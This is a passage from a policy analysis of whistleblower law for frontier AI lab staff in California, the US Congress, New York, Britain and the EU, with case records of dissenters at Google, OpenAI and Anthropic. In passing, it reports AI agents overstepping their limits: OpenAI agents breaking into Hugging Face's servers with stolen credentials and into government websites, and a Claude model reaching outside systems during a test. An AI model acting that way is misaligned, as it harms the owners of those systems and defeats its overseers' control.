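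There are respectable reasons for a narrow law. If it protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could get a rival's secrets by hiring the people who knew them, and a public warning about a dangerous ability could reveal how to reproduce it. People responsible for safety are also best placed to judge whether a risk is real, so their reports should be better informed.

Protecting secrets is a good reason to limit who may receive a report, but a poor reason to limit who may make one. A sales engineer who tells the Attorney General in confidence about a dangerous test leaks no more than a safety researcher who does the same. It is also unclear whether supporters had to narrow the law to get it passed. LawAI noted that the investor Martin Casado and the commentator Dean Ball, both wary of AI regulation, had reacted favourably to SB 53 while it was still a bill. The version LawAI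 described at about that time covered contractors. But the legislators whose votes were needed may have been harder to persuade.

### Whom she tells

A covered employee can report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, her manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. She doesn't have to report to her manager first. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the labs' own incident reports, but it isn't on this list unless it counts as a body she can report a violation of law to. The law doesn't define "federal authority", and the term may not include members of Congress.

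Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. The company has to update the person who reported every month, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out anyone the report accuses. An employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but protection from retaliation requires the stricter standard of reasonable cause for that belief. The law doesn't explicitly stop companies from trying to identify her. If she reports an honest but poorly supported worry and a manager works out who sent it, she may have no retaliation claim even though she used the channel properly.

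Reporting to the state may also achieve little. LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act when nobody has broken a law, the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change what it is doing, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. So even where the law makes retaliation less likely, it does little to raise p, the chance that speaking up changes anything.

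SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect an employee who warns the public, even in an emergency, or one who warns a private evaluator such as METR. An evaluator inside the federal government, such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, probably counts as a federal authority, so whether a warning is protected could depend on which evaluator the employee tells. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that California passed laws that month to certify independent AI evaluators and register auditors. Section 1107.1, as it stood in January, doesn't list such evaluators among the people a covered employee may tell.

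### What she signed

Under SB 53, a developer can't make or enforce a contract that stops a covered employee from making a disclosure the law protects. Since 2022, California has also required non-disparagement clauses in separation agreements to leave employees free to discuss unlawful acts at work, and employers must give them at least five business days to consult a lawyer. These rules help someone who reports a crime or a qualifying catastrophe. They do much less for a former employee who wants to say publicly that a lawful product is dangerous, which OpenAI's lifetime ban on criticism would have prevented.

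SEC Rule 21F-17 sets another limit. Since 2011, it has forbidden anyone to impede a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC doesn't have to show that a clause silenced anyone. In 2015, it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a confidentiality statement, although it knew of nobody the statement had stopped from contacting its staff. The rule covers private companies too. In 2023, the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up SEC whistleblower rewards.

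Whistleblowers relied on this rule in July 2024 when they asked the SEC to investigate and fine OpenAI. They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to give up those rewards and to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal regulators, and included a non-disparagement clause with no exception for reports to the SEC. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected such reports and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. No fine or settlement over the complaint appears to have been made public. This is weak evidence about the complaint's merits, because the SEC investigates in private and can close a case without announcing it.

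If the complaint was accurate, the agreements look hard to defend, because they resemble terms for which the SEC had fined other companies. But a fine would have protected only staff's ability to report to the SEC about securities law. The agreements could still have stopped staff from telling a newspaper that a model was unsafe.

Federal labour law looks less promising than it did in 2023. That year, in *McLaren Macomb*, the National Labor Relations Board ruled that an employer breaks the law just by offering a severance agreement with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms, because these would stop people from discussing working conditions or helping former colleagues. An appeals court upheld the result in 2024 on narrower grounds, and in 2025 the Board's acting general counsel withdrew the guidance on applying the ruling. Anyone relying on the case should check that it still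 stands. The ruling doesn't protect supervisors, which leaves out many senior researchers, and a danger to the public from a model usually isn't a working condition.

Trade secrets are a separate problem, because a lab can sue over them whatever its contracts say. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity if they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The engineer doesn't suspect a violation, so if explaining the flaw means describing how the lab trains its models, she may be protected against dismissal under SB 53 and still be exposed to a trade-secret claim. She would be wise to describe the danger without the technical details, or to see a lawyer first.

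LawAI notes that, beyond these limits, US law usually lets adults sign their rights away. Courts sometimes refuse on public policy grounds to enforce a confidentiality agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but the engineer can't know in advance whether a court would do so in her case.

### What she can recover, and why retaliation is hard to prove

The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for each violation of its whistleblower protections, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million. A lawsuit is a bigger threat, because the employee can claim damages and legal fees. She can also ask for an injunction that reverses the punishment while the case continues. The court needs only reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and it must consider whether refusing the injunction would frighten other staff. The injunction stays in force during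 an appeal. A quick order could help someone whose equity is still vesting, or whose visa depends on the job, more than damages three years later.

Proving retaliation is difficult because the employer decides what reasons to put on record. Sayidali and colleagues describe an executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said that the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Even a fair judge with access to the files could struggle, because a senior person has few peers at the company whose treatment can be compared with hers.

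SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove by dividing the burden of proof. The employee has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. The company then has to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished her anyway. Courts don't attach numbers to these standards, but suppose the second requires about 75% confidence. If a judge thinks it 60% likely that the report contributed to her dismissal and 60% likely that the company would have dismissed her anyway, the employee wins. She would lose if she had to prove that she would have kept her job without the report.

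She still has to show that the lab punished her for the report. That is harder if she reported anonymously, because the lab can say it didn't know who she was. California presumes retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain complaints, but a manager can wait until the 90 days have passed, then give her a smaller equity grant and attribute it to performance. Exclusion from meetings may cost her no money, which makes it hard to value in court and easy to deny.

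SB 53 also doesn't protect a critic's relatives, even those who work at the same lab. Section 1102.5 forbids a company to punish an employee for a family member's report, but only if the report concerns a suspected violation of law.

### What Congress has proposed

The broadest proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a person inside the company who could act. Their reports can cover breaches of federal law and any failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, and the bill sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger.

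Federal whistleblower law has used that phrase for decades to protect government employees. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts haven't taken it to require a catastrophe. But courts do consider how likely and how close the harm is, so a warning about a particular test environment would fare better than a general fear about superintelligence. Under the bill's wording, an engineer telling her manager for the first time may also not yet be reporting a failure to respond, since nobody has had a chance to. She could answer that running the tests at all was the failure. Or she could use another part of the bill, which covers any security lapse that "could potentially" let someone steal advanced AI, such as a test environment that outsiders could get into.

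Under the bill, an employee who won her case could get her job back, double back pay with interest, damages and legal fees. She would first complain to the Labor Department, and if it had not decided within 180 days, she could take the case to a jury. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration. The bill would also forbid discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which might stop a company from shutting a former employee out of a share sale because she had spoken to Congress. Sen. Grassley's office reported in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had backed the bill.

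The bill has barely moved since. In June 2026 it was still in the Senate's health and labour committee, where only one of the 23 members had cosponsored it, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the defence bill by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The amendment would still have to be included in the final text.

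The Great American AI Act, a draft that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in mid-2026, is weaker on this point. Section 113 has the same double back pay and also covers contractors. But according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Obernolte's office, it protects only people who report a violation of federal AI law. Bullock calls this a serious defect because California already protects reports of illegal conduct. The defect is also surprising because Obernolte had introduced the House version of Grassley's broader bill. Bullock says Trahan's office has signalled it may be willing to fix the defect.

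The draft could leave some staff worse off. For three years it would override state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Section 1102.5 should survive because it applies to every industry, but SB 53 might not. If SB 53's whistleblower sections were overridden too, covered employees in California would lose their protection for reporting lawful but catastrophic risks and get nothing equivalent. A court would have to decide whether a rule about retaliation counts as regulating development.

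On 23 July 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and four cosponsors introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act (*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*). The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* summarises its main contents as audits and transparency reports, so anyone following the bill should check whether it still includes section 113. Cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models after the Hugging Face incident, according to Kelley (2026) in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. That month, however, efforts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled in the Senate.

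None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any that haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next one. An employee deciding whether to speak now can safely count only on the protections already in force.

### New York, Britain and the European Union

The engineer would be much better protected in New York. Section 740 of the state's labour law covers employees, former employees and many contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the conduct causing it is legal. They can report to a supervisor or a public body. Before going to a public body, they must usually try to alert the employer, unless the danger is imminent or they reasonably expect the employer to destroy evidence. Illinois has a similar standard for employees who act in good faith.

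British law matters because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 protects workers who tell their employer that someone's health or safety is in danger, if they reasonably believe this and reasonably believe that they are acting in the public interest. A worker can also go to a regulator on an official list if the subject falls within its remit. The list has had no regulator specifically for frontier AI, so she would have to present her concern as a matter of workplace safety or data protection, for example.

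A worker who goes to an evaluator or a reporter can also be protected, but the conditions are stricter. She must believe that what she says is substantially true, act reasonably, and not act for personal gain. In most cases she must also have already raised the matter with her employer or a listed regulator, or have good reason to fear punishment or a cover-up if she did. Any contract term that would stop a protected disclosure is void. An engineer who talks to a newspaper is therefore sometimes protected in London, but almost never in San Francisco.

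The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers the most people, including contractors, job applicants, shareholders, and colleagues or relatives who might face retaliation for someone else's report. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. Once a person shows that she reported a breach and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for another reason. She can go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if the danger to the public is imminent or obvious.

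She still needs a breach to report, or at least conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. The AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an unsafe test environment might count. But the Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and that exemption could cover what the engineer is worried about. Each country writes its own version of the directive, and some go further. Ireland's covers dangers to health and safety that break no law, so an engineer at a lab's Dublin office may not need to find a breach.

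### One warning, four listeners

The table shows whether each regime would protect the engineer, assuming she works where it applies and the lab has broken no law.

| Regime | Her manager | A regulator | An outside evaluator | A reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California section 1102.5 | No | No | No | No |
| SB 53 | Yes, if she is a covered employee and the possible harm is large enough | Same test, for the Attorney General or a federal authority | Only if it is a federal body | No |
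| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, listed labs | Only if she believes the lab misled investors | Same test, for a federal agency | No | No |
| New York section 740 | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Yes, usually after trying her employer | Only if it is a public body | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes, if someone's health or safety is in danger | Yes, if the subject is in its remit | Under strict conditions | Under strict conditions |
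| EU directive | Only if the flaw defeats the purpose of the AI Act | Same test | Only if going public would be justified | Same test, and only if official routes fail or the danger is imminent |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, not in force | Probably | Yes, and Congress too | Only if it is a government agency with the right powers | No |
| Great American AI Act draft, not in force | No | No | No | No |

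The column for outside evaluators is the most troubling, because labs now use evaluators to find the problems that staff worry about. OpenAI's dispute with Tomek Korbak was partly about how he had communicated with METR, a private organisation. An engineer who takes the same concern to the Attorney General and to METR may be protected for telling the Attorney General but lose her job for telling METR.

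One extra fact can change several answers. If the lab's published framework promises an isolated test environment, telling her manager or the Attorney General counts as reporting a suspected violation, and the first row changes from no to yes in both of those columns. The answer is still no for the reporter, and for the evaluator unless it is a government agency.

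## Checking the record of dissent at the labs

Statutes and contracts show what could happen to a critic, and an assessor can also check what happened to the people who have dissented at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic since 2020. Press coverage tends to portray these people as either heroes or leakers, so it helps to write up each case in the same format before comparing the cases.

### Building a case record

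Each record needs six entries:

- the concern, as the person put it before any dispute with the employer
- the route they took
- what they stood to lose by leaving, and what more they stood to lose by speaking
- the company's account
- what happened to the person, including their next job
- whether the company changed what it was doing

The assessor should also record when the person raised the concern, when the company opened any investigation and when it acted against the person. If the investigation began before the person raised the concern, retaliation is a less likely explanation.

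For most people the entry on money will be "unknown", and it is better to leave it that way than to guess. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report on Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, referred to what he had seen in three years at the lab. According to the report itself, the three years covered his time at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and he had spent only four months at Anthropic. Anyone who relied on the headline would have wrongly credited him with a large amount of vested Anthropic equity.

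Ideally the assessor would pick cases by a fixed rule, such as everyone who left a lab's safety teams in a two-year period, whether or not they complained. Gizmodo's timeline of safety leaders leaving OpenAI could start such a list. It includes Jan Leike, who criticised the company as he left, and Andrea Vallone, who led safety research on mental health and whose reasons for leaving the assessor would have to ask about. The cases below are well known because most involved a public fight, so they are not a fair sample.

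### Timnit Gebru and Google

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020 she and several co-authors wrote a paper about large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. It warned about their energy use, the biases they pick up from training text, and the difficulty of checking such huge datasets. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names. She replied with conditions, including being told who had objected, and said she would work out a leaving date if Google couldn't meet them. She also emailed an internal group for women to criticise the company's record on diversity.

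On 2 December, Google told Gebru that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. She said the company had fired her. An assessor should record both descriptions, but hers seems more accurate, since she had offered to discuss a leaving date and Google chose one without her.

Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant work and that its authors had submitted it for review a day before the deadline, when the rules required two weeks. Colleagues replied that reviewers often passed papers at short notice and normally checked them only for company secrets. This is some of the most useful evidence in these cases, because it lets us compare Google's treatment of Gebru with its treatment of researchers who weren't in conflict with the company.

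More than 2,600 Google employees signed a letter protesting Gebru's departure. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised for the doubts her departure had raised among staff. In February 2021 Google dismissed Gebru's co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, who had been searching her own messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said Mitchell had moved confidential files outside the company. That month it also announced changes to how it reviewed research papers and handled sensitive departures. Gebru later founded an independent research institute.

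The terms of her departure aren't public. Google's shares trade on the stock market, so she could presumably sell any that had vested, and she would have lost any unvested shares no matter how quietly she left.

### Two OpenAI departures in 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was developing ways to control AI far more capable than people. He wrote a memo arguing that the company did too little to protect its model weights and research secrets from spies, particularly Chinese ones. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to the board. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* relays Aschenbrenner's account that HR gave him an official warning for doing so and told him that his worry about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

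OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, though Silicon UK noted that it wasn't clear what the two had leaked. Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel he had shared a document on preparing for advanced AI with three outside researchers, after removing anything sensitive. He also said the company had cited the security memo as its reason for dismissing him rather than warning him again. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his departure.

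There are two reasons to take his side seriously. Before he was dismissed, investigators asked about his views on security and about his team's loyalty to the company, neither of which has much to do with whether he leaked a document. Also, a formal warning for writing to the board would be retaliation even if the later dismissal was justified. Izmailov's case supports the company a little, because he had raised no public concern. If he did much the same thing and received the same penalty, OpenAI may simply have been strict about leaks.

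Aschenbrenner said he refused to sign an exit agreement even though equity worth close to $1 million depended on it. He then published a widely read series of essays on AI and started an investment fund. OpenAI added a former head of the US National Security Agency to its board that June, but no public evidence connects the appointment to his memo.

Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May. He wrote that his team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities "for quite some time" (Fortune, 2024), so he had tried arguing inside the company first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had more to do. OpenAI dissolved the team. Within two weeks it had set up a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman and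 three other directors, and Leike had joined Anthropic. Altman left the committee in September.

Nobody has published Leike's equity or exit terms. He posted his criticism on 17 May, the day Vox revealed OpenAI's lifetime ban on criticism and several days before the company began releasing people from it. So either he hadn't agreed to the ban or he was willing to break it.

### The executive who opposed a launch

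The executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 had objected to its plan to offer erotica in ChatGPT. Sayidali and colleagues report that she had also raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the accusation "absolutely false", according to a summary of the Wall Street Journal's report carried by KFGO, a North Dakota radio station.

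Both accounts could be partly true. A company can receive a genuine complaint about someone and pursue it harder than usual because that person has become inconvenient. A reviewer with access to the files should find out whether the colleague complained before or after her objection, whether he or his managers had a stake in the launch, and what penalties OpenAI had imposed for similar findings against other executives. Without those facts, the case belongs in the record as disputed and shouldn't count for or against the company.

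KFGO's summary also mentions a researcher who resigned from OpenAI that same week, after two years, over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. She explained her reasons in the New York Times. Because she resigned, she could choose when to leave and what to say, while the executive had to begin by denying an accusation. Neither the executive's nor the researcher's equity and exit terms are public.

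### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a model. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said this was not a "marketing stunt". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Neither company immediately replied to the Associated Press's requests for comment.

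*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that the former OpenAI and Anthropic employee gave up his equity by leaving. None of his Anthropic equity had vested, so he would have lost it even if he had left without speaking out. The cost of speaking out depended mainly on his OpenAI equity, because he had accused OpenAI as well. The size of that equity isn't public, and neither are the terms he accepted when he left either company.

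Several current Anthropic employees, including Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, backed him under their own names. Marks wrote that human extinction "could happen in the next few years". There has been no report that Anthropic punished either of them.

Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for action. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill requiring a "kill switch" in AI systems, and others proposed a special committee or a special session of Congress. But House Republican leaders showed no urgency, and the House was due to sit for only four more days before the November elections. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", adding that extreme predictions usually damage a person's credibility. Republican senators blocked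 attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills later that month, according to Lau and colleagues.

The companies acted faster than Congress. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down and promised to give outside evaluators access inside the company. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match this. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September. Four days later the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump, who had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" earlier that month.

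Coxon probably doesn't deserve credit for all of this. The day after his post, Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached outside systems during a test, the fourth such incident. OpenAI's pause came as news broke that its agents had got into US government websites. Those incidents would have put pressure on both companies even if he had said nothing. His warning may have made the response quicker or larger, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the incidents.

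Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, was due to testify before New York City Council on 5 October at the invitation of its speaker, Julie Menin. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) listed the other expected witnesses, including the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner and representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The council had to subpoena SpaceX's AI unit, which hadn't answered its requests. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported that Coxon stood by his warning when he testified. The council was considering a bill to give whistleblowers a share of fines on AI companies. The bill would have done little for Coxon, because his main complaint was about the AI race, which no law forbids.

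### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers with stolen credentials in July, the company brought in METR to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR published its report in late August.

On 1 September, The Information ran an article about security concerns over a technique behind Astra, OpenAI's newest model. A month later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Korbak, Balesni and the programme manager Jasmine Wang. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

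The three published a four-page letter on 8 October. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) says the letter was mainly about OpenAI's ability to monitor its most advanced models and its work with outside testers. The three denied giving The Information its story or acting improperly in their dealings with METR. They urged OpenAI to keep its models easy to monitor and to keep its promise to place outside auditors inside the company. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or cutting its access, and wrote that abrupt dismissals like theirs were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past".

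The letter went to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which took the list from TechCrunch.

Each also gave a separate account of the dismissal. Korbak said the head of safety had told him, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Wang said the company had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT hadn't finished removing it. Balesni believed the company had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

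According to CBS News, OpenAI replied on 9 October that a "thorough investigation" had found breaches of clear policies. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it didn't link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) gives more of the statement, in which OpenAI said that the breach of trust went beyond what the three researchers had disclosed and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also praised the three for "their willingness to speak up and challenge ideas".

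Access logs would show whether Wang opened the mailbox after she asked IT to remove her access, and METR could say whether Korbak sent it anything outside the terms of its investigation. It is harder to find out what the three had objected to before the company dismissed them, because the letter came afterwards and the public accounts describe their jobs better than their earlier complaints. A claim of retaliation needs an earlier complaint, or at least conduct that managers disliked for the wrong reasons. Korbak's dealings with METR could qualify as such conduct.

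No independent finding about the dismissals appears to have come out since. On 31 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and keep the training pause until independent oversight existed.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors, so the researchers' worst fear for METR's work didn't come true. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. The letter may not have caused the agreements, because OpenAI had said on 9 October that it was already finalising contracts with outside assessors.

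None of the three has published their equity or exit terms. A reviewer would need to see their grant agreements to know whether OpenAI still has the powers its 2023 documents gave it over dismissed employees' equity.

### The cases side by side

| Person | Concern and route | Equity and exit terms | Company's account | What happened next | Change in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru, Google, 2020 | Harms of language models, in a paper; diversity, in an internal email | Listed stock; terms not public | She resigned | Founded a research institute | New rules on reviewing papers and handling departures |
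| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | Weak security, in a memo to the board | About $1 million, by his account; refused to sign | He leaked information | Wrote essays, started a fund | None clearly linked to the memo |
| Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | Safety losing out to products, argued inside and then in public | Not public | Altman agreed there was more to do | Joined Anthropic | New board committee; his team dissolved |
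| Executive, OpenAI, 2026 | Erotica and child safety, raised inside | Not public | She discriminated against a colleague | Denies it | Not known |
| Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | Race to superintelligence, in public posts | No vested Anthropic equity; some in OpenAI | No immediate comment | Testified in New York | Pledges to slow down, with several possible causes |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, OpenAI, 2026 | Monitoring and outside audits, in a letter after dismissal | Not public | They broke information policies | Dispute continues | METR's work continues, with less access than Altman promised |

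### The four pressures against the record

Of the eight people in the table, only Aschenbrenner has a public figure for the equity at stake, and he supplied it himself. If money keeps people quiet, critics should tend to be people with little to lose. Coxon fits this pattern in the case of Anthropic. Aschenbrenner doesn't, and neither does Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Their cases show that sums of this size don't keep everyone quiet, but an assessor would need the same figures for those who left quietly to find out how many people they do.

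The record is more informative about contracts. Five people in the table were dismissed outright, and in four of those cases the company cited the handling of information. Google gave a similar reason for dismissing Mitchell. No company in the table publicly relied on a non-disparagement clause. This supports Beth Barnes of METR, who said that in her experience confidentiality constrained people more than non-disparagement clauses did.

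Aschenbrenner and Balesni both said they had removed sensitive details before sharing material outside the company. If so, the disagreement was partly about who decides what counts as sensitive, which a lab can settle in advance. People who work on security or with outside testers also share more material than most of their colleagues. They would break rules on sharing information more often even at a lab that welcomed criticism, so four cases out of five don't prove that labs use the rules as a pretext.

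Belief in the mission seems to have encouraged these people to dissent. Leike thought OpenAI was neglecting the task it had set itself, and the three researchers wrote that they were defending its culture. Packer's normative conflict model predicts such dissent from strongly attached members. But Leike and Coxon criticized publicly only when they left, as did Mrinank Sharma at Anthropic, whose letter was much vaguer. Leike at least had argued inside the company for a long time. His belief in the mission may have delayed his public criticism, or he may have thought he could achieve more from inside until he concluded that he couldn't.

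The cases contain hardly any evidence of social punishment. Leike found a senior job at a competitor within two weeks, thousands of colleagues signed in support of Gebru, and Coxon's former colleagues agreed with him in public. But all three had a strong reputation or a huge audience, and a junior engineer who objects to a launch has neither. The researchers' letter describes former colleagues who are now afraid to speak, but their fear is of management. Nobody seems to have publicly asked the eight whether they lost friends.

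### The people who are missing

About half of OpenAI's safety staff left in the few months up to August 2024, according to an October article in Fortune (2024). Most gave no detailed public reasons. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) in August that he suspected they shared his view that OpenAI wasn't ready for what it was building, but that he couldn't speak for all of them. Some may have left for better pay or because they were tired. OpenAI also lost at least seven researchers to Meta in 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. It would be a mistake to count them as dissenters without asking them why they left.

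A case of dissent may become public only because someone happens to talk to a reporter. Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, left in 2025 over what he saw as pressure on the company's economic research. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that WIRED learned of this from sources and saw the internal message in which Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, responded. Without those sources, Cunningham's departure would have looked like any other change of job. OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work.

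Concerns that a lab deals with properly are even harder to see, because nobody has a reason to publicise them. OpenAI's decision to split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, may make them harder still to see. According to The Next Web, the case for the change is that a central team can end up filing warnings without acting on them, and that analysts should work beside the engineers building the models. If that is right, more problems will be fixed early. But an engineer's objection could also be dropped within a product team, and outsiders would see no public dispute in either case.

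An invented example shows how far a public record can mislead. In one year, 400 people at a lab have a serious safety concern. Of these, 300 say nothing and 100 tell a manager. The lab fixes 80 of the problems and dismisses four of the 100 people. All four go public, along with four others who resign in frustration. Outsiders see eight critics, half of whom the lab dismissed, and conclude that anyone who speaks up has a 50% chance of losing their job, when the lab dismissed only 4% of the people who told a manager.

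The 4% doesn't prove retaliation either. If the lab dismisses 3% of its staff in a normal year, about three of the 100 would have lost their jobs anyway, and four or more would lose them by chance in roughly 35% of such years. This reasoning doesn't apply directly to OpenAI's dismissals in October, because three people connected with safety lost their jobs at once. Three unrelated dismissals would be very unlikely to coincide, so these probably had a common cause, which could be either retaliation or a shared breach of policy.

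A lab's public record can look better after the lab gets worse, because more people stay silent. Suppose the lab becomes more frightening and the number who say nothing rises from 300 to 380. If everything else stays in proportion, the 20 who still speak will produce one or two public critics instead of eight.

To correct for this, an assessor needs the anonymous survey and the sample of internal cases described earlier, and the same six entries for people who left without complaint. The assessor can then compare the dismissal rate among people who raised concerns with the rate among similar colleagues who didn't. If a lab refuses to provide those figures, the public cases can show that certain things have happened there, but not how often.

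### Whether so much dissent is a good sign

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from these cases. Few companies have employees who say publicly that the product might kill everyone and then keep working there. On this view, labs attract criticism because they hire independent people and let them talk, and we should worry instead about companies whose employees stay silent.

There is evidence for this. Even the dismissed researchers wrote that speaking freely had been an integral part of working at OpenAI until the week they lost their jobs. Hubinger and Marks spoke under their own names about the most damaging subject they could have chosen, two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public. And if Google's employees had been frightened, fewer of them would have signed in support of Gebru.

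However, this openness differs between labs and may not last. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The four who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for offering few details. The signatories said confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, so the lack of detail could mean that the agreements kept them quiet or that they had little to reveal.

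What the critics are free to criticise also matters. The November 2023 letter supported the chief executive. Hubinger and Marks stayed close to Anthropic's message, and Amodei went further than either of them when he called for a slowdown four days after Coxon's post. An assessor could count the current employees at each lab who publicly criticise one of its decisions, then check a year later whether they still work there and have been promoted at the normal rate. The same check on Hubinger and Marks would first be useful in September 2027.

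## Choosing fixes and weighing the evidence for each

In June 2024, some lab staff signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking AI companies for four commitments that would make it easier to speak up. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the field's best-known researchers, endorsed it. The signatories thought ordinary whistleblower law wasn't enough, because many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated.

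| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban on risk-related criticism, and no threat to vested equity because of it | Partly met: dropped the standard ban and promised not to cancel vested units, but kept mutual agreements | Mostly met: never tied such promises to equity and dropped the standard ban, but kept mutual agreements | No full public commitment |
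| A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Partly met: an anonymous company hotline | Partly met: anonymous reports go to executives | No published route to an independent body |
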